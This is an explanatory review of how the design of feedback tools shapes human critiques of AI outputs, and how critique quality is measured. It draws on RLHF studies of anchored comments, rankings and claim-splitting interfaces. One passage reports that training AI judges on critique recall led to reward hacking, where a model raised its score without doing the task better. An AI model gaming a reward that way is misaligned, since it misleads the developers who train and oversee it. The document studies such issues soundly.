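# How the design of feedback tools affects human critiques of AI outputs

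## How raters criticise AI outputs and how a critique's quality is measured

Companies that build AI systems pay people to judge what the systems produce. A rater (also called an annotator, labeller or contractor) reads an answer, a summary or a piece of code and enters an opinion of it in a tool, usually a web page. Developers use the results to train the system further, to test it, or to work out what went wrong in a particular case. The opinion may be just a click on the better of two answers, or it may be a critique, a written account of what is wrong or right with the output. The tool's design determines what the rater sees and can enter, so it may affect which flaws people notice, how precisely they describe them, and whether a model improves when developers train it on their work.

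Little is known about how large these effects are. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls interface design more art than science, because hardly anyone has studied how small changes to an interface affect its users. He also says that no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect them, which leaves outsiders little to study. Shi (2026), in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, criticises researchers for treating the interface as an implementation detail. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that interface design and training shifted the preferences people expressed even when the researchers held the underlying reward fixed. However, the participants in that study were choosing between sequences of actions, not writing critiques.

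### How a judgement reaches the model

Most human judgements enter training through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps. First, developers have a language model that can already follow instructions produce several outputs for the same prompt, and ask raters which they prefer. Two of these outputs, with one labelled better, form a preference pair. Second, developers use these pairs to train a reward model, a separate model that scores any output. Third, they adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher, with a penalty that keeps it close to its starting point.

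*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) writes the score as r(x, y), for response y to prompt x. The usual way to fit it, the Bradley-Terry model, takes the probability that a rater prefers y to another response y′ to be

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))))

Training moves the two scores apart until the probabilities fit the labels. The reward model receives only the label, so a rater who rejected y′ for an invented quotation and one who rejected it for its tone give it the same information.

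Even when raters give more detailed judgements, developers often reduce them to simple comparisons. Lambert describes early work at Anthropic in which raters recorded their preference on an eight-point scale, which the researchers then reduced to a binary signal for training. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, raters ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and Shi explains that the developers trained on every pair within each ranking. One ranking therefore produced between six and 36 pairs, none of which included the rater's reasons.

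A preferred answer is also only better than the one it was compared with. Lambert points out that both may be wrong, and that a model can still learn something useful from the pair. This does little harm when the comparison is about style, but it becomes a problem when the rater cannot easily tell a right answer from a wrong one. Scalable oversight addresses this situation with methods that help people judge AI outputs they could not judge reliably alone. Bowman and colleagues (2022), whose definition *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes, were concerned with systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. According to *FindTheFlaws* (2025), most of the proposed methods ultimately aim to help a judge identify errors. A second person can check a named error, often with less skill than it took to find, but has nothing to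 check when given only a preference between two persuasive wrong answers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* finds no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight methods in production, so they remain more research than practice.

A correct verdict is also weak evidence of good reasons, because a guess between two options is right half the time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, tested AI judges that write a critique of two answers and then pick one. With the help of another model, they compared each critique with one written by a human rater. Gemini-2.5-pro paired a correct verdict with a flawed critique 26 per cent of the time, and claude-3.7-sonnet did so 34 per cent of the time. Such mismatches almost never occurred on mathematics problems, where a bad method seldom produces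 the right number. The judges were models from early 2025, so the experiment does not show that human raters also guess, but if they did, a tool that stores only a click could not reveal it.

### What a tool can record

Most tools for human feedback on text offer one or more of five formats. Two of these are anchored comments, which the rater ties to a marked passage (called a span) or a region of an image, and general comments, which concern the whole output.

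| Format | What the tool keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Which output the rater prefers, sometimes by how much | All reasons, and whether the winner is any good |
| Rating | A number for one output, overall or for each aspect | Which flaw lowered the number |
| General comment | Reasons in the rater's own words | The exact place, unless the rater describes it |
| Anchored comment | A span and a remark, sometimes with a category of error and a severity | Flaws that have no place in the text |
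| Direct edit | A corrected version | Why the rater made each change, and which changes matter |

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes two weaknesses of the numerical formats that the table leaves out. Pairwise comparisons may hide how strongly a rater feels, and raters calibrate their scores differently, so one person's 4 can be another's 3. Richer formats give people more ways to differ. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) expect comparisons to be the most consistent kind of feedback, followed by corrections and then demonstrations made from scratch. They infer this ranking from the number of options open to the person and do not measure it. They also describe "partial coverage", in which someone scores a whole performance while thinking of one striking part of it. An anchored comment removes this ambiguity by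 marking the part the person means.

The effect of a feedback format is hard to isolate. In *ULTRAFEEDBACK* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 stood in for human raters, scoring answers on four separate aspects and also giving each answer one overall score. On one set of human preferences, a reward model trained with the aspect scores picked the preferred answer 65.2 per cent of the time, against 62.0 per cent with the overall score. On three other sets, the difference was a point or less. Cui and colleagues offer two explanations for the larger gap. Aspect scores may be more exact, or it may have helped that GPT-4 saw four answers together when it scored the aspects but only one at a time when it gave the overall score.

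Current tools often mix the formats. Latitude's *Inline Annotations*, an undated documentation page for software used to review recorded AI conversations, describes a panel beside the text where the reviewer gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down with written feedback. The reviewer can apply the comment to the whole conversation, one message or a selected stretch of text, and can link it to a known issue. Comments on messages or selected text leave highlights in the conversation, which may well steer what a colleague notices when opening it later.

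Shi has proposed a five-stage framework that covers what goes into a feedback tool as well as the format of what comes out. The system samples outputs, transforms them into a visual form, and presents them on an interactive display; the rater then explores and compares them, and finally gives feedback. Shi applies the framework to six interfaces, three of them for language models. Those three differ considerably in the earlier stages, from plain texts side by side to a display that splits both answers into linked claims, but all three collect binary preferences. None of the six collects written criticism, though Shi lists correction and description as types of feedback that future interfaces might support.

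### From reading to recording

To criticise an output, a rater has to read it, notice a flaw, locate it, explain it, judge how severe it is, and record all this in the tool. Raters surely move back and forth between these steps, but separating them lets us describe what a feedback format might change. The claims below are hypotheses about such changes.

A rater choosing between two answers can stop reading as soon as one looks better. Lambert mentions a known prefix bias, in which the opening of an answer has too much influence on the preference. Having to mark flaws passage by passage might make people read to the end. But comparison could help raters find flaws, because they are more likely to notice that something is missing from one answer if the other contains it. A menu of error categories could serve as a checklist, or it could limit raters' attention to the listed errors.

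Anchored comments should be best at showing where a problem is, because in a general comment the rater has to describe the place ("the date in the third paragraph") and may not bother. An experiment on feedback for designers tests roughly this contrast. Anchoring could also weaken the explanation if raters rely on the mark to convey part of their point and write less beside it. With a direct edit, a rater can fix a sentence without saying, or perhaps working out, what was wrong with it.

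Feedback can easily fail to record how severe each flaw is. A rating merges all the flaws into one number, and an edit that moves a comma looks much like one that corrects a drug dose. A severity menu for each comment would prevent this, but raters would have to make one more decision for every flaw. That extra work comes at the last step, when raters report the flaws, and the more fields a tool has for each flaw, the more reason a busy rater has to report fewer of them. Developers can also let an AI draft the critique, as OpenAI did with CriticGPT. This could save effort at every step, but raters might notice only the flaws that the draft mentions.

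Written instructions can affect the same steps without changing the screen. *Shepherd* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) includes the guidelines Meta used to collect human critiques for training a model that criticises other models' answers. Raters saw a question or other context, a correct output and a candidate output. They chose error types from a list, such as arithmetic or missing commonsense, and wrote feedback for each. They had to locate the error precisely enough for someone else to find it easily, quoting the text if necessary, then explain why it was wrong and describe the correction as best they could. They could ignore minor errors. The guidelines define critical errors as those that, if fixed, would make the answer mostly correct.

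These rules come with examples of bad critiques. For an output that calculated 48/2 as 22, the critique "48/2=24" counts as bad because it corrects the result without justifying the correction. "Missing steps" counts as bad because the rater does not say where the gap in the reasoning is. If the output has no error, the rater must say so, because an empty box would be ambiguous.

Raters in the Shepherd set-up could compare the candidate with a correct output, which makes errors far easier to notice than in the cases that scalable oversight is about, where no such output exists. A single expert wrote the critique for each example, so we can't tell from the data whether two experts would have found the same errors. The researchers then joined the remarks on different error types into one running paragraph, which removed much of the structure. They discarded all feedback on redundancy and on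 consistency with the context, which they had found unhelpful, and kept 1,317 examples.

### One answer in three formats

The following example is invented. A teacher pastes in a museum's notice and asks an AI for a summary. The notice says that entry costs £6 per pupil, that the museum opens at ten and closes at five, that bags go in the cloakroom, and that school groups must book two weeks ahead. The AI answers:

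> (1) Entry costs £9 per pupil. (2) A morning is enough for the visit. (3) The museum opens at ten and closes at five. (4) Bags go in the cloakroom. (5) Plan to spend the whole day there.

The answer gives a false figure, £9, and omits the rule about booking. Sentences 2 and 5 contradict each other, and it is unclear from the notice which is right, though either piece of advice would be acceptable on its own.

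If a rater gives an answer a 2 on a five-point scale, someone who reads the rating later learns that the answer is poor but not why.

In a general comment, the rater might write, "The price should be £6. Groups have to book two weeks ahead and the answer doesn't say so. It also says the visit takes a morning in one place and a whole day in another." This comment covers all three flaws. They are easy to find in a five-sentence answer, but in a five-page answer a reader would have to search for the two places that mention the length of the visit.

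With anchored comments, the rater marks "£9", picks "factual error" from the menu, calls it major and types the correction, "£6". This is quicker and shows exactly where the error is. The missing rule has no passage to mark, so the rater can mark the entire answer, attach the comment to a nearby sentence, or leave the omission unreported. The contradiction is between sentences 2 and 5. Marking only one of them flags a sentence that may be correct, and marking the whole span from one to the other includes two correct sentences.

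The omission may well be the worst of the three, since a class that turns up without a booking could lose its visit. It is also the hardest flaw to report in a tool that only allows anchored comments. A box for general comments next to the marked ones would help, as does Latitude's option to comment on the whole conversation. Reporting a contradiction would require a way to link two spans, which is not among the three comment targets in Latitude's documentation.

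### Measures of a good critique

Most experiments check a critique against reference flaws, which are flaws that the researchers know about in advance, often because they planted them. Two fractions follow:

Recall = reference flaws that the critique mentions / all reference flaws

Precision = claims in the critique that are true and matter / all claims in the critique

Some studies, including the work on CriticGPT, call recall "comprehensiveness". Invented problems and nitpicks lower precision. If the museum rater, using anchored comments, reports the price and the contradiction, leaves out the booking rule, and adds that the sentence about bags is dull, recall and precision are both 2/3. The general comment scored 3/3 on both. F1, a common way to combine the two, is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) and is high only if both are high.

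Researchers who count the claims in a critique must first decide what counts as one claim. *The Critique of Critique* (2024) divides a critique into the smallest pieces of information that can stand alone and counts those. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses a language model to extract individual claims from an AI-written critique, each supported by a word-for-word quotation. It does not count a bare verdict as a claim, but it does count vague praise and every repetition. A critique that makes one sound point three times therefore has three claims, and its precision depends on how the researcher treats the repeats. Papers also use the word "precision" differently. Metz and colleagues use it to mean that feedback stays the same when someone measures it again.

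If the reference is another person's critique, a real flaw which that person missed will look like an invention. In their study of AI judges, Wang and colleagues tried several ways of deciding automatically whether an AI-written critique was sound, and compared each with labels on 49 examples. When their strongest model judged the critiques without seeing a human critique, it was right 73 per cent of the time. Measuring overlap with the main points of a human critique, using F1, raised this to 92 per cent. Recall against all the points of the human critique did best, at 94 per cent, but that is a difference of only one example. They chose F1 for training because recall tended to lead to reward hacking, where a model raises its score without doing the task better. This may be because adding complaints to a critique can never lower its recall.

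A specific critique tells a reader which part is wrong and in what way. "Could be clearer" may be true of the museum answer, but it is too vague to be useful. Researchers can account for severity by weighting each flaw or by dropping small flaws before they count. Accuracy against a reference usually covers only the verdict, meaning whether the rater judged a bad answer to be bad. On the Shepherd study's seven-point scale, a critique that misjudges whether the answer is correct can score at most 3, however good its details. The top scores also require the critique to identify the most important errors.

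Scores on such a scale depend on who gives them. In the study by Wang and colleagues, critiques by Alpaca, a small model of that period, averaged about 4.7 from GPT-4 and about 2.9 from people. The comparison is flawed because people saw the critiques of several models together, while GPT-4 saw them one at a time.

Inter-rater agreement needs to be corrected for chance. Cohen's kappa does this with the formula (p − e) / (1 − e), where p is the share of cases on which two raters agree and e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If two raters each call 80 of 100 answers flawed, they would agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of the answers. If they actually agree on 80 per cent of the answers, kappa is only 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38.

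Agreement on spans is stricter than this agreement on a verdict, and it depends on what counts as a match. If one rater marks "£9" and another marks "costs £9 per pupil", they disagree under an exact-match rule but agree under an overlap rule. If both notice the contradiction but one marks sentence 2 and the other marks sentence 5, they disagree even under the overlap rule. Low agreement on spans can therefore mean that raters see different flaws, that they mark different boundaries for the same flaw, or that the flaw has no single location. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* describes the habit of treating disagreement as noise around one fixed preference. That habit is risky for critiques, because two raters who each find a different real flaw disagree, yet together they catch more than either does alone.

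Improving one measure can easily worsen another. Pressing raters to list more problems will tend to raise recall and lower precision. A short menu of categories may raise agreement simply because raters have fewer options, and may lower recall for flaws that are not on the menu. Raters who share a bias, such as the weight they give to an answer's opening, will agree with one another even when they are wrong. Exact claims are easier to get wrong than vague ones, so a tool that improves specificity could make precision look worse. Several of these measures also trade off against time. A tool that doubles the minutes per answer halves the number of answers the same budget covers, so developers should compare the time per real flaw found.

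Developers ultimately care most about how critiques affect a trained model, although this measure is the furthest removed from the rater. Wang and colleagues gave their AI judges a reward of 0 for a wrong verdict and 1 for a right one, with a bonus if the critique also matched the human critique closely enough. From about the seventieth training step onwards, two small models trained this way did better on held-out data than the same models trained on verdicts alone. The result supports the view that written reasons contain information that a preference label lacks. The experiment does not show which tool would collect the best reasons, because all its human critiques came from the same existing dataset.

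## Experiments comparing comments tied to a marked part with general comments

To learn how a feedback tool affects critiques, researchers need the same people to criticise similar outputs in several tools. *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (Wu, Swearngin and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of this kind at Apple, in which 21 professional designers used four tools to criticise AI-generated screens for apps and websites. Two of the tools differed mainly in whether designers could mark the part of the screen they were criticising. Because the study used screens, its results may not carry over to written answers. CH-Wang and colleagues have run training experiments with marked passages in written answers.

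### The same designers in four tools

The researchers first had Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, a model that writes code, produce 32 web pages for each of about 200 written descriptions of a screen. For each description, they kept the eight pages rated highest by UIClip, an automatic scorer of screen designs, so that the designers would not spend time on obviously broken pages. The designers had between two and more than 30 years of experience. Each joined a video call of about an hour and used all four tools in a random order, spending 10.5 minutes on each after a short tutorial.

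In the ranking tool, designers saw two screens side by side and chose the better one, or the better starting point if both were poor. In the commenting tool, they saw one screen and typed a list of general comments in a box. In the tool that Wu and colleagues call "sketching", designers drew a box or placed a point on the screen and then typed a comment about that region, so these comments were anchored. In the revision tool, they opened the screen in a design program and improved it themselves. The times in the table below are the designers' total working time divided by the number of items.

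| Tool | Items completed | Time per item | Comments per screen | Average length of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 1,063 pairs | 12 seconds | – | – |
| General comments | 152 screens | 87 seconds | 1.9 | 87.1 characters |
| Anchored comments | 181 screens | 73 seconds | 2.7 | 42.2 characters |
| Revision | 64 screens | 207 seconds | – | – |

With anchored comments, the designers covered about a fifth more screens and made more comments on each. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 290 general comments and 490 anchored ones in the same working time. The anchored comments were about half as long as the general ones. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because designers no longer had to describe which element they meant.

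Anchored comments were also typically about a detail ("make this text larger"), whereas general comments more often judged the screen as a whole ("the screen has poor information hierarchy", meaning that the layout does not make clear what matters most). Wu and colleagues drew this contrast from reading the comments and do not say how many were of each kind. Still, the same designers wrote both sets, so the difference can't be due to one group being fussier than another.

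The difference between 2.7 and 1.9 comments may reflect how designers divided up their complaints rather than how many flaws they found. One designer might complain about the information hierarchy after seeing the same small heading, crowded buttons and hidden price that another would mark one by one. Wu and colleagues had no list of reference flaws, so they could not calculate recall or precision for either tool. Anchoring could even have lowered recall for problems with the whole screen, such as the missing booking rule in the museum example, because they have no obvious place to mark.

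### From comments to preference pairs

Wu and colleagues needed preference pairs to train a reward model on each kind of feedback. Rankings already had that form. For each revision, they paired the designer's edited screen with the original and labelled the edited one as better.

Comments needed an extra step, in which the researchers gave Qwen2.5-Coder the original page's code and the designer's comments and told it to rewrite the page accordingly. They then labelled the rewritten page as better than the original, without having designers check that it did what they had asked for.

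For anchored comments, a program also searched the page for the element that best matched the designer's box, measured as the area they shared divided by the total area they covered. Qwen2.5-Coder received that element's code along with the comment. For example, if a designer drew a box around a price and wrote "make this larger", the model received the code for the price. If the designer instead wrote "make the price larger" as a general comment, the model had to find that code itself.

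Six members of the research team, all experts in human-computer interaction, picked the better screen in each of a sample of pairs to estimate how many pairs had the right label. They did not know which tool a pair came from or which screen had the "better" label. Over 695 ratings, the experts agreed with the label 61.7 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Agreement was 49.2 per cent for rankings, 57.3 per cent for general comments, 63.6 per cent for anchored comments and 76.1 per cent for revisions.

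These percentages measure different things. For rankings, they measure how often two people prefer the same one of two AI-made screens. Agreement was hard to reach here because UIClip had already removed the worst screens, and with them the easy comparisons. For revisions, they measure how often a designer's edit made the screen visibly better. For both kinds of comment, they measure how often an AI's rewrite made the screen better, so an excellent critique followed by a bad rewrite counts as a disagreement.

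Wu and colleagues argue that revisions also let designers disagree without contradicting one another. Suppose a checkout screen makes the total cost hard to find. One designer might highlight the total in colour, and another might move it to an emptier part of the screen. Both fixes improve on the original, and a model can learn from both. With a ranking tool, the designers would have had to choose between two screens that might both hide the total.

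### Whether the gap in agreement could be chance

The gap between anchored and general comments is 6.3 percentage points. Wu and colleagues report no test of it, so the calculation here is not theirs. Nor do they say how many of the 695 ratings went to each tool. But the plain average of the four percentages is 61.6, almost the same as the overall figure of 61.7, which suggests a nearly even split of about 174 ratings per tool. On that assumption, the standard error of the gap is

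√(0.573 × 0.427 / 174 + 0.636 × 0.364 / 174) ≈ 0.052

or 5.2 percentage points. A 95 per cent interval for the gap runs from about −4 to +17 points, so the data are compatible with no difference at all. If the two percentages had stayed the same, the experts would have needed about 460 ratings per tool for the gap to pass the usual test of significance.

The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the formula treats every rating as independent even though each designer contributed several pairs. The experts must also have rated some pairs more than once, since there were 174 ratings and only 152 pairs from general comments. Revisions beat both kinds of comment by a margin larger than chance would explain under this calculation. The study therefore gives fairly good evidence that designers' own edits produce cleaner pairs than AI rewrites, but only weak evidence that anchored comments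 produce cleaner pairs than general ones.

### Training on the four kinds of feedback

Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of the four sets of pairs. Each reward model started from a version of UIClip that had never seen human preferences. Because the designers had worked only on the better pages, the researchers mixed in extra pairs from the full range of pages, which UIClip labelled automatically. In training, the reward model incurred a loss unless the preferred screen outscored the other by at least a small margin, m:

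loss = max(0, score of worse screen − score of better screen + m)

To improve Qwen2.5-Coder, the model that writes the pages, the researchers then had it generate about 400,000 new pages from some 11,600 descriptions and scored them with the reward model. For each description, they paired the top-scoring page with a randomly chosen one and trained Qwen2.5-Coder to favour the top-scoring page.

Members of the research team then made 405 comparisons of screens from six models, without knowing which model had made which screen. The six were the four models trained on designer feedback, the original Qwen2.5-Coder, and a version trained with UIClip alone. The model trained on anchored comments did best, and the one trained on revisions also beat the original. Training on general comments or rankings brought no gain or a slight loss, and the model trained on rankings came last.

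Wu and colleagues reported these results as Elo ratings, where a higher number means more expected wins, with 95 per cent intervals. These intervals are bound to be wide because there were only 405 comparisons, or 27 for each of the 15 pairs of models. With 27 comparisons, the win rate between two models has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points either way. Each model's win rate against all the others has a margin of about 8 points, so small differences between the models could be due to chance.

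The version trained with UIClip alone also beat the original, even though UIClip had not been trained on designers' feedback. The reward models for rankings and general comments started from UIClip too, but the models trained with them did no better than the original. Adding this feedback seems to have cancelled the benefit.

Wu and colleagues explain this order as a trade-off between quality and quantity. The designers covered nearly three times as many screens with anchored comments as with revisions, which may have made up for the noisier labels. Another rough calculation, also not from the paper, fits this explanation. If we treat the experts' choices as correct, correctly labelled pairs outnumber wrongly labelled ones by about 49 for anchored comments, 33 for revisions and 22 for general comments, while for rankings the wrong labels outnumber the correct ones by about 17. Anchored comments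 come first and rankings last, as in the training results. However, members of the same team both rated the pairs and judged the trained models, so their shared taste could explain some of this match.

The reward model built from anchored comments also improved two other page-writing models, a smaller Qwen2.5-Coder and the newer Qwen3-Coder. The judges preferred screens from the trained Qwen3-Coder to those from GPT-5, a much larger OpenAI model from 2025, even though the feedback covered only 181 screens. But Wu and colleagues trained only Qwen models, and they did not try the other three kinds of feedback on the two additional models, so the result supports their training method more than it supports anchoring.

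### Better critiques or easier repairs

In the two comment conditions, people's critiques reached the reward model only through the pages that Qwen2.5-Coder rewrote. Anchored comments could therefore have produced better training data even if they didn't help designers notice anything extra. Wu and colleagues suggest that the boxes helped Qwen2.5-Coder find the right part of the page. They also think it struggled to act on broad requests, such as improving the information hierarchy, and expect stronger models to make better use of general comments. The larger number of comments per screen may also have led to more changes, and therefore to a bigger visible difference between the original and the rewrite.

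This may not matter to a developer who only wants a better model, since the tool is useful if a box helps an AI repair a page. But it matters a great deal for scalable oversight, which needs people to notice more errors.

A follow-up experiment could separate the two effects. Researchers could remove the boxes from the anchored comments before the rewriting, and ask someone else to add boxes to the general comments. If the advantage then shifted to the general comments, it would come from the rewriting. Researchers could also plant flaws in the screens, such as a misaligned button or pale text on a pale background, and count how many of those flaws the designers reported in each tool. Judges from outside the research team would make both comparisons more convincing.

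Rankings may also have performed poorly partly because of the choice of participants, who were designers with little practice at ranking. They reported spending about a third of their working time on tasks like revision, about a quarter each on tasks like general and anchored commenting, and only 9 per cent on anything like ranking. Raters who compare answers all day might do better with rankings, although Wu and colleagues note that earlier research also found low agreement when designers ranked screens.

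### Whether anchoring helps the critic or the recipient

Research on writing and peer review raises the same problem, because an anchored comment may help the critic who writes it, the writer who receives it, or both. Lou, Crowley and colleagues (2025) studied recipients in *AnchoredAI*. In their study, 22 university students revised essays with help from an AI, which replied in a chat window in one interface and attached short comments to the relevant passages in the other. With each interface, every student spent up to eight minutes on the grammar, word choice and style of one essay, and up to eight on the argument and structure of another.

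When working on grammar and style, the students changed 22.5 per cent of the text with the chat and 6.8 per cent with anchored comments. They pasted an average of 199 words at a time with the chat and 35 with anchored comments. On the structural task, they again pasted smaller pieces with anchored comments, but the share of the text they changed did not differ significantly between the two tools. One student admitted to having "just copy-pasted the whole revised essay" from the chat.

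Students felt more in control and more like the main contributor to the revised text with anchored comments than with the chat. They also found the work much harder, rating its mental demand at 81 with anchored comments and 52 with the chat on a standard workload questionnaire. Lou and colleagues regard the extra effort as useful because it made students consider each change. They may be right, but their results cover how students revised and how they felt about it, not whether the essays improved. The interfaces also differed in more than anchoring, since the chat could supply a long rewritten passage ready to paste, while the anchored comments averaged 29 words.

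Even so, the experiment makes the repair explanation for the Apple results more plausible. Students who received anchored comments about language made their changes near the marked passage and left more of the surrounding text unchanged. Qwen2.5-Coder may have behaved similarly when it received a comment with the piece of code to change.

There is less evidence about critics, the people who write the comments. Lou and colleagues cite an experiment by Wojahn and colleagues, who found that the structure of an annotation interface affected the number and kinds of tasks collaborators discussed during revision. This agrees with the change in content that Wu and colleagues saw, but discussing more tasks doesn't necessarily mean finding more real flaws.

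Lou and colleagues also cite classroom studies in which anchored comments sped up peer review and improved students' writing. It is unclear from the improvement whether the anchors helped reviewers notice more or helped writers understand the comments more easily. Wu and colleagues mention a case where it is clearer who benefited. With d.note, a tool for revising interface designs, designers carried out suggested changes more efficiently and with fewer requests for clarification than with drawings on static images. The benefit was to the recipients of the feedback. However, this was not a comparison of anchored and general comments, because a critic can also point to specific parts by drawing on an image.

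### What different reviewers mark on the same essay

When comments are tied to marked passages, researchers can see whether two reviewers object to the same passage. *FOXGLOVE* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared the comments of 14 writing instructors and four AI models on 69 argumentative essays by twelfth-grade students. Two instructors reviewed each essay independently. Instructors and models all attached each comment to one or more neighbouring sentences and assigned it to one of five parts of an argument (position, claim, evidence, counterclaim or rebuttal). They then ranked their three most urgent comments and added one general comment on the essay. The study shows how much reviewers differ when they use the same tool, but it cannot show the effect of tying comments to passages, because every reviewer used the same format.

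About 40 per cent of both the instructors' and the models' comments concerned claims, about 6 per cent concerned rebuttals, and both groups tended to comment on the same regions of an essay. Agreement about particular sentences was much lower. When Liu and colleagues compared pairs of comments on the same essay, only 17.0 per cent of pairs from instructors overlapped at all, compared with 18.0 per cent of pairs from an instructor and a model and 19.2 per cent of pairs from models.

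These figures understate how much reviewers agreed about where to comment. Instructors wrote about four anchored comments per essay. If two instructors marked exactly the same four separate passages, only four of the 16 possible pairs of comments would overlap, or 25 per cent. Overlap also varied by subject. When both instructors' comments were about counterclaims, 36 per cent of pairs overlapped, compared with 17 per cent for claims, probably because an essay contains many claims and few counterclaims, so reviewers have fewer places to mark a counterclaim.

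Reviewers agreed on which problems were urgent only slightly more often than chance. Where two comments overlapped and both had a rank from one to three, the ranks matched 38.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 33 per cent for random ranks. This is a bad sign for tools that ask raters to choose the severity of each flaw, at least if only one rater sees each output.

Instructors highlighted 42.8 per cent of an essay on average, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each highlighted more than 80 per cent. Highlights that cover most of a text do little to direct a reader's attention. The models' anchored comments were also longer, averaging 84 words compared with 35 for the instructors' comments.

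Two other instructors rated 105 of the comments on five-point scales without knowing who had written them. Their agreement was only fair (kappa of about 0.36). They scored the models' comments higher on everything except tone. The gap was largest for specificity, where the models' anchored comments averaged 3.80 and the instructors' 1.96. Liu and colleagues then estimated what the scores would have been if all comments had been the same length, and that gap fell from 1.85 points to 0.45. The raters may have mistaken length for quality, or the longer comments may have contained more useful detail.

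In the same ratings, instructors' general comments scored higher for specificity than their anchored comments, 2.50 against 1.96. This is the opposite of what we would expect if marking a passage led people to write more specifically, and it fits the earlier worry that a mark can weaken the explanation beside it. But the raters saw only ten general comments by instructors, which tended to be longer and were meant to summarize the others, so chance or length could account for the difference. The scores also depend on how much credit raters gave for the highlight itself, since a comment like "Make this text larger" is vague on its own but clear beside a box.

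Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their rules probably shaped the results. Asking for comments on five parts of an argument may have drawn attention to the kinds of feedback that this format makes easy to express and missed others, such as praise.

### Why chatbot users give thin feedback

The designers and instructors in these studies had agreed to give feedback, and the tools prompted them for it directly, but ordinary chatbot users rarely volunteer any. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset of about a million ChatGPT conversations, fewer than 4 per cent of which contained feedback. Much of that feedback was as vague as "wrong" or "The flow is not natural".

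To find out why, Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 people who regularly used chatbots for tasks such as writing, coding and research. They identified four barriers to good feedback, which they call common ground, verifiability, communication and informativeness. Their analysis draws on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, which hold that cooperative speakers try to be truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as the situation requires.

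Anchoring seems most likely to help with communication. It might also make a short remark more informative, as it did for the designers' comments. It can do little to help people verify an answer, because a user or paid rater who cannot tell whether the answer is true will not know which sentence to mark.

Sharma and colleagues then built FeedbackGPT, a chat interface with six aids, each aimed at one of the barriers. Twenty people worked on two tasks, using FeedbackGPT and ordinary ChatGPT. They gave more frequent and higher-quality feedback with the aids. Because FeedbackGPT combined all six, the comparison does not show how much each one contributed. The result counts against the idea that people give chatbots poor feedback simply because they have nothing better to say.

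Sharma and colleagues also cite research suggesting that people give each other detailed comments only when they expect the benefit to outweigh the effort and any social awkwardness. Clicking a thumbs-down button takes almost no effort but conveys very little, while an empty text box lets users say much more but leaves them to work out what would be useful and how to phrase it. Anchoring a comment reduces that work by letting users point to the part they mean. A rubric, which researchers have tried with novice critics, reduces it further by suggesting what to look for.

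## Experiments on how responses are laid out for the rater

Anchored comments and rubrics change what raters enter. Developers can also change only how the screen displays the text, so that raters still pick the better answer or give a score. Layout can affect critiques because a rater has to notice a flaw before describing it. To compare two long answers side by side, the rater has to read both, remember their contents, and look back and forth for differences. A better layout might remove some of this work, but most layout experiments record only the rater's verdict, not a critique.

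### Splitting two answers into linked claims

In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built an interface for comparing pairs of responses. They based it on the decomposition principle, which they credit to J. Scott Armstrong. Under this principle, people often judge more accurately when they break a hard judgement into parts, especially when they are unsure. For instance, someone may guess a city's spending on school meals more accurately by estimating the number of pupils, the price of a meal and the number of school days, then multiplying the three.

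DxHF prepares the two answers in three steps. First, GPT-4o splits each sentence into claims containing one piece of information each, keeping the original words as far as possible. A sentence saying that an actor "has written and directed two short films" becomes one claim about writing and another about directing. Second, a separate model scores each claim from 0 to 1 for its relevance to the conversation, and the interface shows less relevant claims in paler grey. Third, the program links claims with similar meanings across the two answers, and GPT-4o labels each link with a keyword. Pointing at a keyword highlights both claims and the matching passages in the full answers, which stay on the screen. Raters can also hide the claims and read only the answers.

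In the museum example, suppose a second answer gave the right price and mentioned the booking rule. DxHF would probably link "Entry costs £9" to "Entry costs £6", so the rater would see that one of them is wrong. The booking rule would not be linked to anything in the first answer, which might draw attention to the omission. But DxHF would not link the contradictory claims about the length of the visit, because they are in the same answer and it only links claims between answers. If both answers left out the booking rule, nothing on the screen would suggest that it was missing.

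The principle also fits this task less well than it fits the school meals, where the person knows to multiply the parts. No such rule exists for adding up two lists of claims, and one dangerous error can outweigh ten correct statements.

### The crowd study

Shi and colleagues recruited 160 native English speakers through Prolific, where people take part in studies for pay. Each participant made five comparisons with DxHF and five with an ordinary side-by-side display, choosing the more helpful answer and rating their confidence from 1 to 5. They chose accurately 66.3 per cent of the time with DxHF and 61.6 per cent with the ordinary display (p = 0.029), but took 18 seconds longer per judgement with DxHF. At these rates, using DxHF yields one additional accurate choice in about 21 comparisons and adds a little over six minutes of rating time.

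When the researchers left out people who had given the top confidence rating, 138 participants remained and the gain rose to 6.4 percentage points (p = 0.006). The decomposition principle predicts this increase. But participants rated their confidence after seeing the answers in one of the tools, and some said that DxHF made them more confident, so the tool may have affected who counted as unsure. Shi and colleagues also report no test of whether the gain was larger for unsure raters than for confident ones.

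The experiment used only ten comparison tasks. The p-values reflect variation between participants, not between tasks, so a few conversations that happened to suit DxHF could account for much of the result.

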